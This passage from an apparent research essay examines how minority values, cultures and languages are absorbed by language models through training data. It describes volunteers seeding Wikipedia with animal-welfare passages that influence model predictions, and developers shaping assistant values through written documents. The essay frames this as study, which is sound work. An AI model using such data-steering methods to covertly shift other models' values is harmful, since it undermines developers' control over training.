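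Developers may also face conflicts between minority values. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that almost all the models it tested struggled when compassion for animals conflicted with cultural and religious sensitivities, and that many gave priority to those sensitivities. A model that defers to a religious minority's customs may therefore seem indifferent to animals, and one that puts animals first may seem insensitive to the minority.

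### Minority languages and cultures

Evidence on cultures comes mostly from comparing finished models. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Tao and colleagues found that major GPT models were closer in their values to English-speaking and Protestant European countries than to many others. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model's cultural alignment depended on the language of the prompt and the mix of languages in its pretraining data. The link with training data is plausible, but countries differ in many ways besides how much text they produce.

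A prompt's language can act as a cue, like the religious greeting in the 2% example. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers translated models' non-English answers into English, then asked a language model which culture each answer reflected. It matched most answers to a culture associated with the original language. The researchers hypothesize that this depends on how much of the pretraining text about a culture is written in that culture's language.

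*Double Trouble* (2026) comes closer to showing a cause, because it compares models pretrained on two languages with models pretrained only on English. The second language changed how the models represented English internally. The researchers used common physical terms as a control and compared the effects with ordinary variation between English-only training runs. They measured only internal representations, so the results don't show whether the models' answers changed. They also warn against treating an effect of one language's training data as a trait of its speakers.

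Text in a minority's language can express values other than the minority's own. For instance, state media supplied a large share of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb, so a model prompted to answer in Uyghur may express the state's values as well as those of Uyghur writers.

It is also unclear how well values transfer between languages. Invented facts hardly transferred in Gaber and colleagues' experiments. But when Seawell and colleagues finetuned their model only in English, its compassion score on 84 questions in other languages also changed, falling from 38.6% to 22.9% with the helpfulness data and rising to 48.6% with the coding data. This suggests that values transfer more readily than facts, at least out of English. A minority would usually need values expressed in its own language to affect answers in English.

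*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, calls for causal studies that connect training choices to how appropriately models treat different cultures. Until researchers run more of these studies, most explanations of cultural biases will rest on correlations.

### Whether coherence gives a minority extra weight

A small group with consistent, well-argued views might influence a model more than its share of the text would suggest. There is a lack of direct tests of this idea. The nearest evidence is from Krestnikov's arithmetic experiments, in which a correct solution had at most the influence of 2.3 random errors. If a coherent 2% minority had the same extra weight against an incoherent majority, its probability would be

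(2.3 × 2) ÷ (2.3 × 2 + 98) ≈ 4.5%.

That would more than double its influence but would not make its values the default. Real majorities are also rarely as incoherent as random errors, so the true advantage would probably be smaller.

Coherence may help more by making a group easier to recognise. If a group's positions on diet, farming and medicine usually occur together, a model can predict the others from any one of them. A prompt that expresses one position could then elicit the whole viewpoint, even if it is rare. This follows from the Bayesian calculation and fits the experiments with personas, but it only concerns values that a prompt can elicit.

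The CaML experiments can't settle the matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their documents' effect may have been helped to last by the similarity between them, which averaged 0.476, compared with 0.207 for their questions and answers. But the model also learned from about 27 times as many tokens of documents (5.12 million) as of answers (0.19 million). Nor does the similarity show that the documents were well argued, since the researchers deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations".

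Something other than coherence could explain a minority's success, such as quality filters keeping more of its writing. Olmo 3's midtraining data was filtered more strictly than its pretraining data, yet the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was nearly the same, at 1.66 and 1.77. Ceron and colleagues found that differently curated datasets leaned in the same direction on each issue, though not always to the same degree. So filters don't seem to explain the overall political lean, but these comparisons involve very large groups and may not apply to a dialect or a small religion.

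A minority might also be over-represented in an influential source. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied Wikipedia, which many developers give extra weight in training. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that includes one of the paper's authors, made 125 edits adding sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers finetuned a small Llama model on 118 of these passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each one affected the model's predictions. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers.

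The random passages were about other subjects, so this result mainly shows that text about animal welfare affects predictions about animal welfare. The researchers did not measure the model's values, so the result doesn't show that the volunteers' viewpoint changed them. The most influential passages tended to contain concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027, while brief statements of a politician's position had less influence. If anything, this suggests that specific information matters, but it gives no evidence about coherence.

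The preferences of the people or models that rate answers may also affect which minority values a model absorbs. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that these preferences have limited influence on a model's stances when the rated answers take similar positions. Raters' preferences could matter much more if a developer asked them to choose between opposing values.

The evidence is strongest that developers' choices influence which minority values models absorb. Changing the finetuning dataset changed a model's stance on immigration, and concern for animals differed greatly after different types of later training. A developer can make a minority value a default by writing documents that attribute it to the assistant, whether or not the value's supporters argue well, and the value can fade if the next dataset never mentions it.

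To test the effect of coherence alone, researchers could write two sets of documents supporting the same minority value. The sets would match in number of documents, length, sources and subjects, but the reasons given would support one another in one set and conflict in the other. After training a model on each set and giving both models identical post-training, researchers could test them with and without a cue for the group to see whether coherence had made the value easier to elicit, more common by default, or neither.
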